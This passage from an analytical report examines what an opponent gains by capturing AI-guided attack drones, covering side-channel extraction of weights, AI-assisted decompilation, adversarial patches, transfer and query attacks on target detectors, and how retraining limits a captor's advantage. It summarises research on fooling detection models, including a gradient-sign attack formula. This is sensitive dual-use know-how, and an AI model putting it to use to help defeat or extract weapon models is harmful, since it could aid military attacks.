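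- Errors can accumulate. The attack uses the weights it has already recovered to find the next one in the same sum, so a wrong value can spoil those that follow. Even if 99.9 percent of the weights were right, 1,900 would be wrong, and the copy might not behave like the original.
- Measurement may take much longer than a day. Deeper layers may need more recordings, and extra computers do not speed up the recording on a single drone. A captor with several working drones could divide the job.
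- The drone may not cooperate. The researchers controlled the software on their boards and could feed them suitable inputs. Secure boot could deny a captor that control, and the drone's program might accept images only from its own camera.

The analysis ran on ordinary graphics cards, and newer ones would shorten it. Using as few recordings as *Kraken* did would reduce both the measurement and the computing. The estimate of a week could therefore be too long or too short, though the obstacles look larger than the possible savings. The published experiments support a narrower conclusion, that encrypting a drone's storage does not put its weights permanently out of a state's reach.

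### AI agents and the software around the model

A captor who can read a drone's storage still has to understand what is there. The guidance software is normally stored as machine instructions, without the names and comments its programmers used. Turning these back into readable source code is called decompilation, and until recently it took experts a great deal of time.

AI agents have made it much easier to reverse-engineer software. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, reported in October that hobbyists were using them to rebuild the source code of commercial games, which used to take volunteer teams years. One of the largest sites for such projects announced that it would close because AI had "broken the community aspect" of the work, according to VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026). McClure (2026), in *The game reverse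 engineering community is the latest casualty of AI*, describes other groups that have also given up.

Rebuilding a game's source code suits AI agents because a computer can automatically check the result against the original program. A captor who can read a drone's drive has its original program and could run the same kind of check. The rebuilt source code could show how the drone prepares camera images for the network, how confident the network must be before the drone attacks, and when a simpler tracker takes over. Even with the network's weights, a captor needs to know how the images are prepared to reproduce the drone's behavior accurately.

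Decompilation does not recover the weights, which are numbers with no source code to recover. If they are on an unencrypted drive, the captor can copy the file. If the drive is encrypted, AI agents have no program to rebuild until the captor gets past the encryption. Agents may still save time on a side-channel attack by helping with the reverse engineering it requires. Horvath and colleagues first had to work out from Nvidia's compiled software how the chip carried out each layer's calculations. A captor could do that work on a store-bought Jetson before recovering any drones.

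## How much full knowledge of a model helps an attacker fool it

Extracting the weights of a protected model could take a captor a week on 1,000 rented computers, if it works at all. The captor can also try to fool the model without the weights, by preparing adversarial examples on a similar public model or by experimenting on the captured drone. White-box access is worth the effort only if it makes attacks much more successful than these methods do.

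### What an attacker can calculate from the weights

Suppose a target-recognition model gives an image x a score s(x; w), its confidence that the image contains a truck. The attacker wants to lower this score while changing the image as little as possible. Anyone who has the weights w can calculate the gradient ∇ₓs, a list with one number for each pixel. Each number is the rate at which the score rises as that pixel gets brighter. The simplest attack uses only the signs of these numbers. It darkens the pixels that raise the score and brightens the pixels that lower it, all by the same small amount ε:

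x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ s(x; w))

In *Impact of Query and Non-Query Black-Box Evasion Attacks on UAV Intrusion Detection*, Aboelmagd, Mishra and colleagues use a version of this one-step method against software that detects tampering with a drone's navigation data.

A linear model shows how much the weights help. Let the score be a weighted sum of 1,000 pixels, where every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and let the attacker change each pixel by 0.05. If the attacker knows the weights, all the changes push the score in the same direction, and it falls by

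1,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.5

That would take a confidence of 0.9 down to 0.4. If the attacker chooses the direction of each change at random, most of the changes cancel out. The score typically moves by only

√1,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 0.016

This is about 32 times less, and the score is as likely to rise as to fall.

The advantage of a calculated change over a random one grows with the square root of the number of values in the image. A color picture of 640 by 640 pixels has about 1.2 million values, so in a linear model the calculated change would move the score about 1,100 times as far as the random one. This helps explain why ordinary camera noise hardly affects a detector, while a calculated change of the same strength can defeat it.

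### Why real networks and real scenes are harder

A real network is nonlinear, so its gradient is accurate only near the image for which the attacker calculated it, and one large step may fail to fool the network. Attackers usually take many small steps and recalculate the gradient after each one, which is easy for somebody who can run the model in private.

The camera is a bigger obstacle. The attacker in the example changes every pixel by an exact amount, but soldiers under a drone cannot reach the image inside its computer. They can only change the scene, for instance by fixing a printed pattern, called an adversarial patch, to the roof of a truck. The patch covers a small part of the picture, and its apparent size, angle and brightness change as the drone moves. The printer and the camera also alter its colors.

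Researchers account for changes in view by simulating many views while they calculate the pattern. The resulting pattern lowers the score somewhat in most views, while a pattern made for one exact view could lower it much more in that view. The 32-fold advantage in the linear example is therefore a poor guide to how much the weights would help an attacker on a battlefield, and only experiments can provide a better estimate.

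### Attacking a model through a substitute

In the linear example, an attacker who lacks the real weights could use those of a substitute model. If the two sets of weights have the same sign for 75 percent of the pixels, a quarter of the changes raise the score instead of lowering it, and the score falls by 0.25 overall instead of 0.5. With 60 percent agreement, the score still falls by 0.1, about six times as far as random changes would typically move it. A transfer attack can therefore work even if the substitute is not very good.

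The best substitute for the target model may be the public model its developers started from. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) studies this kind of gray-box access. *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025), which covers the same research, reports more than 20,000 comparisons. Attacks that used only the public weights did better than a method that queried the target model, and they were often almost as effective as white-box attacks.

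Other studies suggest that this also holds for other kinds of model. *On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing* (2025) describes attacks on models for overhead imagery that require knowing only the public model they were built on. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that attacks on programs that detect faked images transferred much better between models with the same pretraining. If the V2U runs a retrained YOLOv5, as Bondar reports, an opponent could prepare attacks on the public YOLOv5 before extracting anything from a drone.

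An attack can also fail almost completely to transfer to another model. *Towards more transferable adversarial attack in black-box manner* (2025) measured detectors by mean average precision, a standard score of how well a model finds and labels objects. A white-box attack reduced one detector's score from 33.5 to 0.02 percent. The same attack reduced the score of a second detector, built around a different network, only from 53.7 to 45.0 percent. A version designed to transfer better reduced the second detector's score to 43.3 percent.

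An attacker who has never had access to the target model cannot know which of these outcomes to expect. Someone who has captured a working drone can find out by showing it the altered images, even without the model's weights. That is a large advantage over someone whose first test of the pattern is against an attacking drone.

### Experimenting on a working drone

A captor who can feed images to a working drone and read its scores can estimate the gradient from how the scores change. This takes 1,001 queries in the linear example, one for the original image and one with each pixel changed. The captor then knows the sign of every weight and can lower the score by the full 0.5. The same approach would take about 1.2 million queries for the 640-by-640 color picture, or more than 11 hours at 30 images a second, and the captor would have to repeat it after every step. A captor with the weights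 can get the same information from a single calculation.

Practical methods need far fewer queries because they do not treat every pixel separately. In *ColorFD*, Guo, Qiu and colleagues (2026) searched for the best positions and colors for a few plain squares, using only the detector's outputs. Query attacks can also work better than transfer attacks. Aboelmagd and colleagues tested both on three neural networks that normally caught over 99 percent of attempts to falsify a drone's data. The best transfer attack on each network cut the detection rate to between 35 and 77 percent, and the best query attack cut it to between 32 and 48 percent. These networks process flight and radio data, so the figures may not apply to networks that process camera images.

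The captor can also train a copy of the model on the drone's outputs, then calculate gradients on the copy. *AI Model Extraction Attacks*, which researchers from Thales and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology presented at a military communications conference in May 2026, tested a defense against such copying. The attackers divided 2,500 queries among themselves to copy a model that recognizes handwritten digits. The researchers rated the defense by its F1 score, which falls when the defense misses attacks or raises false alarms.

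| How the attackers sent their queries | How the defense looked for them | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| From one client | Each client separately | 63.2% |
| From 400 cooperating clients | Each client separately | 0% |
| From 400 cooperating clients | All clients together | 90.8% |
| From 400 clients, hidden in ordinary traffic | All clients together | 2.0% |

In the last case the defense still flagged nearly all the hostile queries, but about 99 of every 100 alarms were false. The experiment measured how well the attackers avoided detection on a very simple task, so it does not show that 2,500 queries would be enough to copy a drone's detector.

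A working drone can provide much of the benefit of white-box access even if its weights stay hidden, because nobody monitors or limits the captor's queries. The captor does not need 400 clients and could collect millions of answers, compared with the 2,500 that the attackers in the experiment had. If the drone's software accepts images only from its own camera, the captor can put pictures in front of the lens, though this is slower. The method fails if the drone's computer does not work or the captor cannot read the model's output.

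### Digital tests with different levels of knowledge

*Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors* (Gazit, Itzhakev and colleagues, 2025) provides an unusually direct comparison because it tests attacks on the same five detectors with and without access to their weights. The detectors, which included a YOLOv5, found drones by their radio signals. Software turned each signal into a picture, and the detector looked for the drone's characteristic marks in it. The attacker tried to hide one type of drone by transmitting a weak extra signal.

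| Attacker's knowledge | Model on which the attacker calculated the signal | Average precision for the hidden drone |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | None | 0.90 to 0.98 |
| Random noise | None | 0.90 to 0.98 |
| Weights | The target detector | 0.00 to 0.08 |
| Architecture only | The same architecture, trained on other recordings | 0.35 to 0.62 |
| Neither | The other four architectures, trained on other recordings | 0.33 to 0.64 |

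The attack that used the weights reduced precision by about 0.91 on average, compared with 0.45 for the attack that used only the architecture and 0.43 for the attack that used neither. Knowing the weights roughly doubled the damage, while knowing only the architecture added very little. This matters for captured drones because investigators can often identify the architecture long before they can extract the weights.

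Half the damage may still be enough, because the attacker only has to bring the detector's confidence below its threshold. Gazit and colleagues also tested a transmitted signal in an office, 3 to 7 meters from the antenna. They had calculated the signal on substitute models for all five architectures, without the targets' weights. The detectors missed 72 to 100 percent of the drone's signals, compared with 10 percent or less before the attack. The drone was switched on but not flying, and results for other drone types were less consistent.

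An earlier RAND test, from about 2022, found that full knowledge gave an attacker a much smaller advantage. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple network to sort tiny photographs into ten categories with 73 percent accuracy. Accuracy fell to 8 percent when the attacker had full knowledge of the network, and to 10 percent when the attacker had the training data and architecture but not the weights. It fell to 15 percent when the attacker had only the architecture, 16 percent with only the training data, and 18 percent with neither. Random guessing would give 10 percent, so the model was nearly useless in every case.

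This test may understate the value of the weights for two reasons. First, the researchers used the one-step attack, but an attacker with the weights could have taken many smaller steps. Second, the substitute learned from the same collection of photographs as the target. The researchers suspected that this made the substitute unusually good, and blurring the substitute's training pictures did make the attack slightly weaker. A captor's own pictures of tanks would probably differ more from the opponent's training pictures.

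Camouflage patterns for people transferred well from one detector to others. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, used one YOLOv10 detector to design clothing patterns that look like military camouflage. Compared with random patterns in the same colors, the designed patterns lowered that detector's average precision by 0.32 to 0.43 on computer-generated people. Across YOLO models from versions 9 to 12, the average drop was about 0.37. All these models came with public weights trained on the same photographs, which makes transfer easier. Changing the colors of a finished pattern removed most of the effect, so errors in dyeing or printing could make the camouflage much less effective.

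Guo and colleagues compared their query attack with two white-box methods on 407 aircraft in overhead images. The query attack hid 71 to 95 percent of the aircraft, depending on the detector and the version of the attack. The white-box methods hid 59 to 95 percent, and random patches hid only 3 to 11 percent. An older query method hid 43 to 50 percent, so the quality of the search made a large difference.

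This does not show that querying a model helps an attacker as much as having its weights, because the methods used different kinds of patches. The query attack also adjusted its squares to each image, but someone painting a truck has to choose the pattern before knowing what picture the drone will take.

### Printed patterns outdoors

*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports digital and outdoor results for a detector that finds cars from above, assuming white-box access throughout. In the digital test, the detector's mean average precision was 56.2 percent on ordinary images, 20.0 percent with a random pattern on the car's roof, and 6.0 percent with a calculated pattern. Nearly three quarters of the loss therefore came from covering the roof, which requires no knowledge of the model. Simulated rain, fog and other changes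 in conditions reduced the score to 34.2 percent without any pattern.

The outdoor results, which the paper credits to a 2022 study by Du and colleagues, come from three cars filmed in sun and shade. When the camera was about 40 meters up, a printed pattern on the car's roof reduced the detector's average confidence to between 20 and 34 percent of its normal level. When a drone filmed from about 60 meters, confidence fell to between 21 and 75 percent of normal, depending on the car and the light. The pattern was a sheet about 1.2 meters long, which made it practical to carry.

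Strips laid around the car reduced confidence the most in the digital test, but outdoors they did worse than the roof pattern. In the two reported outdoor cases with strips, the detector kept 43 and 75 percent of its confidence. Woo and Lee suggest that small placement errors and changes in viewpoint shift the strips out of line with the car, while a roof pattern moves with the car. The outdoor results do not include a random pattern, so it is unclear how much of the effect depended on knowing the detector's weights.

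The RAND team had less success with a Jeep in the desert. They attached printed patterns to it and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet, or about 120 meters. In computer tests, the patterns had reduced detection almost to zero for three models. Outdoors, they stopped working above about 100 feet, or 30 meters, because the camera could no longer resolve their details.

The two experiments are compatible because the effect depends on how many pixels the pattern fills, and the lens, the resolution and the size of the print matter as much for that as the height. The RAND result also shows that fooling a detector does not always protect the target. At 100 feet, the patterns made the models identify the Jeep as two separate objects, but a drone that steered toward either one would still have hit the Jeep.

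Some other physical tests are even further from combat. Guo and colleagues stuck colored paper on model aircraft and photographed them with a fixed camera, and YOLOv5 missed all the aircraft they tested. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) projected patterns onto 3D-printed model cars and photographed them with a smartphone. These tests show that a pattern can still work on a real surface, but they do not test it from a moving drone at an angle the attacker did not choose.

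### RAND's doubts about battlefield use

Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks meant to hide objects were less of a risk to US military AI than academic research implied. They could not reproduce some published attacks and suspected that the papers included only the best examples. Their other reasons were distance, the large number of video frames and the availability of simpler methods.

Their main scenario was a surveillance aircraft looking for a valuable target from up to 250 kilometers away. At such distances, they estimated, a pattern might have to be as large as a football field, which would rule it out for anything that moves. Size is less of a problem against a loitering munition, because the pattern gets larger in its image as it approaches the target.

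However, the pattern has to work while the drone is still choosing a target. At 30 meters per second, a drone covers the last 30 meters in one second. Fooling the model at that point may be too late, especially if the drone has already locked on with a simpler tracker.

The calculation about video is also less conclusive than it looks. Suppose a pattern fools the model in 99 percent of frames and the camera records 30 frames a second. The average time between correct detections is then

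1 / (30 × 0.01) ≈ 3.3 seconds

Zhang and colleagues considered this enough to track a vehicle. The calculation assumes that errors in different frames are independent, but two frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart are almost identical. A pattern that fools the model in one frame will usually fool it in the next, so correct detections would come in groups when the view changes. A drone that circles for several minutes would still see the truck from many angles, and it might need only one good view to attack.

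RAND's argument about simpler methods has better support from its radar test than from its voice test. In the radar test, the team simulated small metal reflectors on military vehicles. The model's mean average precision fell from 57 to 32 percent, although placing the reflectors required no knowledge of its weights. Retraining almost completely restored the score. In the voice test, a sophisticated attack lowered a speaker-identification program's accuracy from 82 to 70 percent. Adding static lowered it to 56 percent, and slowing the recording lowered it to 32 percent. But the researchers had calculated the sophisticated attack against a program that transcribes speech, so the result does not show that static would lower accuracy more than a white-box attack on the speaker-identification program itself.

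Woo and Lee's random roof pattern supports the same argument for cameras, since covering the car accounted for most of the effect. A tarpaulin, a net or smoke may therefore be good enough. Smoke lasts for minutes and requires some warning, but a calculated pattern is always in place, which could be useful against drones that transmit nothing and so give little warning.

### The obstacles that capture removes

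Capturing the weights gives an attacker full knowledge of the model. RAND considered the lack of this knowledge a serious problem for attackers, although its own test on small photographs suggested that they could do well without it. The other experiments suggest that the benefit depends on the substitute model an attacker would otherwise use. Full knowledge adds very little if the substitute happens to resemble the target, but accounts for nearly the whole effect of the attack if it does not. An attacker with the captured weights also no longer has to guess how closely a substitute resembles the target.

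The RAND team's desert tests assumed that the attacker had complete knowledge of the models, but the patterns still failed when the camera was too high. Obtaining the weights would not have prevented this failure. An attacker with a captured model would face the same limits of distance, angle and light.

The rest of the captured drone could help with those limits. It includes the camera, the lens and the software that prepares each image for the model, so the captor can film a printed pattern from the heights at which the drones usually search instead of relying on simulations. This test doesn't require the weights, but it does require surviving hardware or an identical camera from a shop. An attacker who knows only the name of a public model has no comparable way to check the pattern.

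An attacker still has to put the pattern where the drone will see it. An army would have to cover many vehicles, keep the patterns clean and visible, and accept that they may draw human observers' attention. A pattern made for an ordinary camera also may not affect a second type of sensor, so Zhang and colleagues recommend combining several types. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (Zhu, Ming and colleagues, 2026) reports that patterns that change only visible colors fail against infrared cameras. The paper's own attack targets both kinds of camera, but part of it shifts the vehicle's infrared image to one side. The researchers did this with software, and soldiers could not do it by printing a pattern. The Molniyas recovered in Zaporizhzhia carried only a camera, so they lacked the protection of a second sensor.

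None of these experiments used the model from a real weapon. The published accounts of the V2U and the Molniya do not describe anyone hiding a target from them with a calculated pattern. If somebody had, outside observers might struggle to tell, because a drone that flies past a truck looks the same whether a pattern fooled its model or the light was poor. The army that made the pattern would also have good reason to keep it secret.

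## How long knowledge of a captured model stays useful

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. One was that a cipher system should not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. Another was that its users must be able to change the key at will. An enemy who captures a machine built on these rules learns how it works but still needs the key. If the enemy captures the key too, they can read messages only until the users change it.

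Changing a cryptographic key after a device is captured works because the new key is unrelated to the old one. A neural network has no separate key to change, because the weights that recognize a truck are also the secret its owner wants to keep. New weights have to do the same job as the old ones, so the two models will agree about most trucks and may make some of the same mistakes.

Radar is a closer parallel to a captured model than a cipher is. An air force that loses a radar's secrets has to alter the equipment itself, and the enemy can use what it has learned until then. The Royal Air Force (RAF) had such an opportunity in the summer of 1944.

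### The night fighter that landed at Woodbridge

On July 13, 1944, a German Ju 88 night fighter landed almost out of fuel at RAF Woodbridge, an emergency airstrip in Suffolk. It had taken off from Volkel in the Netherlands, and its crew got lost when they could not reach their base by radio, according to Aviation Safety Network. The pilot had flown in the opposite direction to the one he intended and thought he was near Berlin. The British captured the three crewmen and an undamaged aircraft with up-to-date radar.

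Their intelligence report, which Aircrew Remembered's *German Ju 88 Lands at RAF Woodbridge* reproduces, is dated only three days later. By then inspectors had found that the fighter's main radar, the SN-2, worked at about 90 megahertz. They had also identified a receiver, called Flensburg, that homed in on Allied radars such as Monica, which British night bombers carried to warn of fighters behind them. A German pilot with Flensburg could follow Monica's signal to the bomber. The aircraft had already gone to the RAF for test flights.

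The frequency led to a countermeasure very quickly. British bombers dropped strips of foil, known as Window, to fill German radar screens with false echoes. Such strips reflect best when they are about half as long as the radar's waves. At 90 megahertz the waves are

300 / 90 ≈ 3.3 meters

long, so the strips needed to be about 1.7 meters. The British had found an effective new type of Window by July 23, ten days after the landing, according to Heroes of Our Time's *one of our junkers has landed*. The RAF also used an airborne jammer called Piperack against the SN-2, as the RAF Historical Society's *Journal 28 Seminar Electronic Warfare* notes.

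The RAF took longer to act on the discovery about Monica, although crews could have protected themselves by switching the radar off. Heroes of Our Time reports that Bomber Command would not accept that Monica attracted fighters. Further trials began on July 31, probably to establish how well Flensburg could home in on it, though the squadron's records are unclear about their purpose. The RAF later changed the radars on its Lancaster bombers and the way crews used them. Aircrew Remembered credits these changes with saving many thousands of aircrew, but does not explain how it reached that estimate.

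After the capture, the British had to work out what the equipment did, devise a countermeasure, test it and persuade commanders to use it. A captor with an AI model has to do much the same work, and also has to extract the weights if they are protected. Persuasion could again be slow, because a commander may doubt that a printed pattern will hide a truck.

The British had an intact aircraft that they could fly, and nothing in it was encrypted, so ten days is fast for a captor. Germany also could not retune every SN-2 in service by sending its airfields a new file. The owner of an AI model may be able to do something close to that.

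### A simple timing model

Suppose that a model serves for L days before its owner replaces it. The captor needs T days to recover a weapon, analyze the model and field a countermeasure. If the captor recovers a weapon on the model's first day in service, and the countermeasure stops working when the model is replaced, the number of useful days is

U = L − T

or zero if T is larger than L. With T at 30 days, a model that serves for 90 days leaves the captor 60 useful days, and a model that serves for 14 days leaves none. If the first recovery comes d days later, the captor loses another d days. An owner who launches dozens of drones a day should expect d to be small.

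Protection that a captor eventually defeats can still help, because it increases T. Suppose the 30 days consist of 5 to get a drone to a laboratory, 9 to extract the weights, 6 to design and test a pattern, and 10 to print and distribute it. Without encryption, the captor could skip the extraction, and T would be 21 days. The captor could then use the pattern for a week against a model that serves for 28 days, instead of not at all.

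The owner can shorten L by replacing the model after discovering that it is compromised, though a patient captor can delay that discovery. The owner can also replace the model on a fixed schedule, which works even if the owner never learns of the capture.

### What survives retraining

The timing model assumes that a countermeasure becomes worthless when the owner replaces the AI model. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) tested a similar assumption on a malware detector. Training is partly random, so training the same model again produces different weights. An attacker who had the detector's exact weights and could change 10 bytes of a file evaded detection 90 percent of the time. The success rate was 35 percent when the attacker prepared the file using the weights from one training run and used it against a detector from another.

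Retraining therefore removed more than half of the attack's effect but left 35/90, or about 39 percent. Call this remaining share r. If the captor recovers every new version on its first day and uses the previous countermeasure while preparing the next, the average effect over a model's life is

(rT + L − T) / L

as long as L is at least T. With r at 0.39, this is about 80 percent of full strength for the 90-day model, compared with 67 percent if retraining removed every weakness. For the 14-day model the captor is always using an old countermeasure, so the average is 39 percent instead of zero. Frequent replacement still halves the captor's advantage, but it doesn't eliminate it.

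The value of r could be quite different for a drone's camera than for computer files. Attacks on the radio-signal detectors kept about half their effect without the exact weights, while one attack on an image detector mostly failed against a different architecture. An owner who changes the architecture as well as the weights may therefore get more protection, but would have to check that the new network runs fast enough on the drone. Protection may be weaker if the owner starts each version from the same public model and trains it on mostly the same pictures.

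Frequent replacement also has a drawback, because it can leave a captor with several versions of the model. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* found that attackers did better when they prepared a file to fool models from several training runs at once, and that even one extra run helped considerably. A captor who recovers five successive versions has five such models without training any. The captor has full knowledge of each version in use for fewer days, but the collection may reveal weaknesses that the next version will share.

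Researchers have tried to design replacements that avoid this problem. *Post-breach Recovery* (2022) proposes pairing each new version with a defense against attacks built on any earlier version, and *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning* (2024) also aims for a replacement that resists attacks calculated from the leaked model. Both assume the owner has detected the leak. A drone maker could instead treat every version as leaked from its first launch.

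### Retraining in Ukraine

Neither army publishes how long its models stay in service, but there is evidence of how quickly they could be replaced. According to CSIS, Ukrainian developers prefer small models trained on small datasets, partly because such models are quick to retrain. They retrain frequently to keep up with new decoys and camouflage. Frequent retraining would shorten L even if nobody were thinking about capture.

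The best figure for how quickly a model can be updated comes from Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that identifies drones and missiles by their sound. CSIS reports that when a new type of weapon appears, the team needs about a week to collect enough recordings to train the model. It then updates all the stations remotely. A drone maker would probably find it harder to update its drones, because Zvook's stations stay in place and have a data link.

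Building a good model also takes more than collecting pictures. In Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* (2026), developers said their main difficulty was getting enough properly labeled and cleaned data. One described this and the training itself as the most expensive and time-consuming part of the work. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War reported that Ukraine was short of computing power and AI specialists.

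Ukraine has since made more data available to its developers. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons* (2026) describes a training platform, Avengers Labs, with 5 million labeled battlefield frames and a steady supply of new ones. The ministry also says Ukrainian forces use more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems to strike targets. If Russia obtained the model from one of these systems, it would not automatically have the others. But developers who train on the same frames may produce models with the same weaknesses, which is the risk Comiter saw in shared military datasets.

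### Retraining in Russia and Mushtra-E

Russia has at least one system designed to keep models current. Mushtra-E, from the drone maker Kronshtadt, retrains the networks that military drones use to find and recognize targets. Bondar reports that it automates the whole cycle, from taking in and checking new images to retraining the network and redeploying it. Kronshtadt offers one version for large drones at permanent airbases, another for tactical units in the field and a third for air force headquarters, and users can link them in a hierarchy.

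The system accepts training data only from the user's own drones. This keeps sensitive images away from outside companies and makes it harder for an opponent to insert misleading ones. Retraining in the field could also produce different models on different parts of the front, so a model captured in one place might not match the drones flying in another. But a field unit's equipment would hold training images and the means of retraining, so an opponent who captured that equipment could reach the fifth level of possession.

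No public evidence shows how often Mushtra-E replaces a model, or that it has shortened the life of any model in combat. Kronshtadt's record is a reason for doubt. The company promoted drone swarms from 2021, but Bondar found no confirmed use of them. By August 2025 industry observers thought Kronshtadt was heading for bankruptcy, after it had lost a strategic investor and accumulated debts and lawsuits. GosNIIAS, a state aviation institute and its partner on Mushtra-E, maintains its own database for training image-recognition networks, so the work might continue without Kronshtadt.

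The Lancet is a better example of retraining in a widely used weapon. In footage published in January 2024, a Lancet locked on to an armored vehicle and then swerved into a pile of debris, according to the Institute for the Study of War. Bondar reports that the Lancet's manufacturer has since apparently retrained its networks on larger and better datasets. The update dates are not public, so this case does not give a value for L.

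Russia repeatedly changed the V2U's radio link in 2025 and early 2026, which suggests that it changes its hardware quickly. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* (2026) argues that advantage increasingly depends on this ability to keep changing a weapon after it enters combat. But a drone with a new modem or battery may still run the same AI model, so a captor has to compare the model files from successive drones to find out whether the weights have changed.

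### Models that learn during flight

Some drones could change their own models between launch and capture through online learning, in which a model keeps adjusting its weights as new images arrive. In *FIRA*, Huang, Oygenblik and colleagues study what happens when such a drone crashes and its owner cannot recover it. The ground station's copy of the model is then out of date, and the radio link is often too slow to send every change along with the drone's other data.

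The system selects and transmits only the most important weights. In 95.8 percent of 48 simulated crashes, it correctly determined whether the model caused the crash. Sending 5 percent of the neuron groups was enough to detect that someone had corrupted the model.

Without such a system, a captor who recovers the drone may know its final weights better than the owner does. These weights may be less useful against other drones, because each drone learns from what it sees on its own flight. The loss depends on how much their weights now differ. Drones that start with the same weights and fly for half an hour may still share most of their weaknesses.

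Learning during flight also lets an opponent corrupt a model without capturing it. In an example from Huang and colleagues, an army paints a mark on its tanks, and a drone following them gradually learns to rely on the mark. When the army removes the mark, the drone loses its target. A loitering munition has little time to benefit from learning, so this is a serious risk to take. The published examinations of the V2U and the Molniya do not report that either drone learns in flight.

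### Weapons already in storage

A new model protects only the weapons that carry it. Suppose workshops install one version for L days, and soldiers launch each drone within S days of installation. If nobody updates the stored drones, that version can appear at the front for up to L + S days. With a new version every 14 days and storage of up to 60 days, an early captor who needs 30 days would have

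14 + 60 − 30 = 44

useful days instead of none, although fewer and fewer drones would carry the old version toward the end.

Installing a new model on stored drones is harder than sending the file. A slow drone link of 0.25 megabits per second could transfer the smallest standard YOLOv5 model in about two minutes and the largest in about an hour and a half. But a drone in a crate is switched off, and the Molniyas recovered at Zaporizhzhia had no antenna. Somebody would have to open each crate, connect the drone to a computer, install the model and check that it worked. At ten minutes a drone, updating 2,200 of them would take about 370 hours. An army can manage that at a few depots, but it is much harder when the drones are spread among hundreds of frontline positions.

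Bigger changes take longer. CSIS reports that the Ukrainian company ZIR needs several weeks to a month to fit its target-recognition kit to a new type of drone, because each type requires manual adjustments. Loading new weights into an installed kit should be much quicker. An owner who also changes the architecture to make old attacks less effective may have to repeat some of the testing on every type of drone that uses the new architecture.

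Even a short key can take time to replace when many people use it, as with the GPS key exposed aboard the EP-3. Updating drones that a country has sold or given to its allies may take even longer, because the model's owner no longer controls when or whether anyone updates them.

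## Other uses of a captured model

When an owner replaces a model, the captor's methods of fooling it become less effective, but the captured copy is still useful. Its target list is evidence of what the enemy was trying to hit, and the captor can retrain the old weights for a new job. Several of these uses require much less than white-box access, and some, such as breaking into the enemy's networks, barely involve the model.

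### Target lists and maps as intelligence

A captor needs only readable storage to recover a drone's target categories and terrain images, and an air defense commander can use them without understanding neural networks. If recovered drones list propane tanks as targets, the commander can move interceptors closer to gas stations. If images from several drones cover the same strip of land, it is probably a flight route, and crews can wait along it.

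The maps may be out of date within days, but the categories probably last longer. A new category could reveal a new kind of target before the first attack on it.

### What the files can prove about intent

A captured model's list of object categories gives a war-crimes investigator only partial evidence of who meant to hit what, because a detector can recognize objects that the drone never attacks. YOLOv5's public weights, for example, cover elephants and umbrellas as well as people, so a drone that used them unchanged would have a "person" category even if its developers wanted it to attack only trucks. The guidance code is better evidence because it determines what the drone does after each detection.

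A category that the developers added themselves is also stronger evidence, because someone had to gather or generate the pictures and label them. Propane tanks appear to be such a category. But the list of categories does not show what the operator or the commander knew. A gas station can be a lawful target if an army is using it, and the model contains no record of whether the commander believed that.

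The result of an attack can also differ from its aim, as it did in the Zaporizhzhia strike. The drone's files could help prove that somebody planned to hit fuel tanks at a civilian gas station, but they could not prove that anybody planned to kill the three people who died. A prosecutor might still argue that sending an experimental system into a city was reckless.

The weights would allow a more useful test, in which an investigator shows the model 1,000 pictures of ambulances and civilian vans and counts how many it labels as military vehicles. The investigator could also run this test on a working unit if it accepted the pictures and output its labels. A high error rate would show that the weapon was dangerous to civilians and that its developers could have found this out. Showing that they knew would require their test records, which a drone does not normally carry.

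Data recovered from a drone may not settle a dispute about its target, as a case from the winter of 2025–26 shows. Russia accused Ukraine of sending 91 drones to attack a residence of President Putin in the Novgorod region. According to The Jerusalem Post, Admiral Igor Kostyukov then handed a US military attaché what he described as the controller of one of the drones, and said that its decoded memory confirmed the target "without question". Ukraine denied the attack. The Moscow Times' *U.S. Finds Ukraine Did Not Attack Putin’s Valdai Residence* (2026) recounts a Wall Street Journal report in which an anonymous US official said the CIA believed Ukraine had aimed at a military facility elsewhere in the region.

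Only Russia had held the wreckage, and a file of coordinates is easy to fake. Even a genuine file would show only where one drone was supposed to fly, and some points on the route may be there to avoid air defenses. Investigators can make tampering harder by calculating a digital fingerprint of the drive as soon as they recover it. Anyone can check later copies against the fingerprint, but this cannot rule out changes made before it was calculated.

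People can alter the outside of a drone too. United24 Media's *Russian forces shoot down own drones then claim them as trophies* reports that some Russian officers put Ukrainian markings on the wreckage of their own drones to deceive their superiors. The outlet is Ukrainian, so this claim also comes from one side in the war.

Courts have reason to be careful with anything soldiers collect. Wells (2025), in *Battlefield Evidence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Warfare*, explains that troops may have only five to ten minutes at a site and may contaminate an item, fail to photograph where it lay or leave gaps in the record of who held it. Courts have still relied on such material, such as the captured German documents that were the main evidence at Nuremberg. Those documents recorded the regime's crimes in detail, but a model file does not record who decided to use the weapon or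 why.

A state that was using a captured model to hide its own tanks would want to keep the model secret, but a fair trial may require showing it to a defense lawyer. Wells notes that if the state had shared the model with an ally, the ally would ordinarily need permission before disclosing it.

### Retraining the captured weights

Samuel White, a researcher in military law at UNSW Canberra, argued in an August 2026 article for the Lieber Institute that a captured model, unlike a captured tank, can go on learning from the captor's data and end up in a completely different weapon. A captor can repair or upgrade a tank, but it remains much the same machine. White writes that a model's weights contain "thousands, perhaps millions, of operational decisions encoded mathematically", so capturing them is like acquiring "institutional experience".

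The captor would do this by fine-tuning, which requires the weights and the architecture. Training starts from the captured weights w instead of random ones, and for each new picture x with the right answer y the algorithm makes a small correction:

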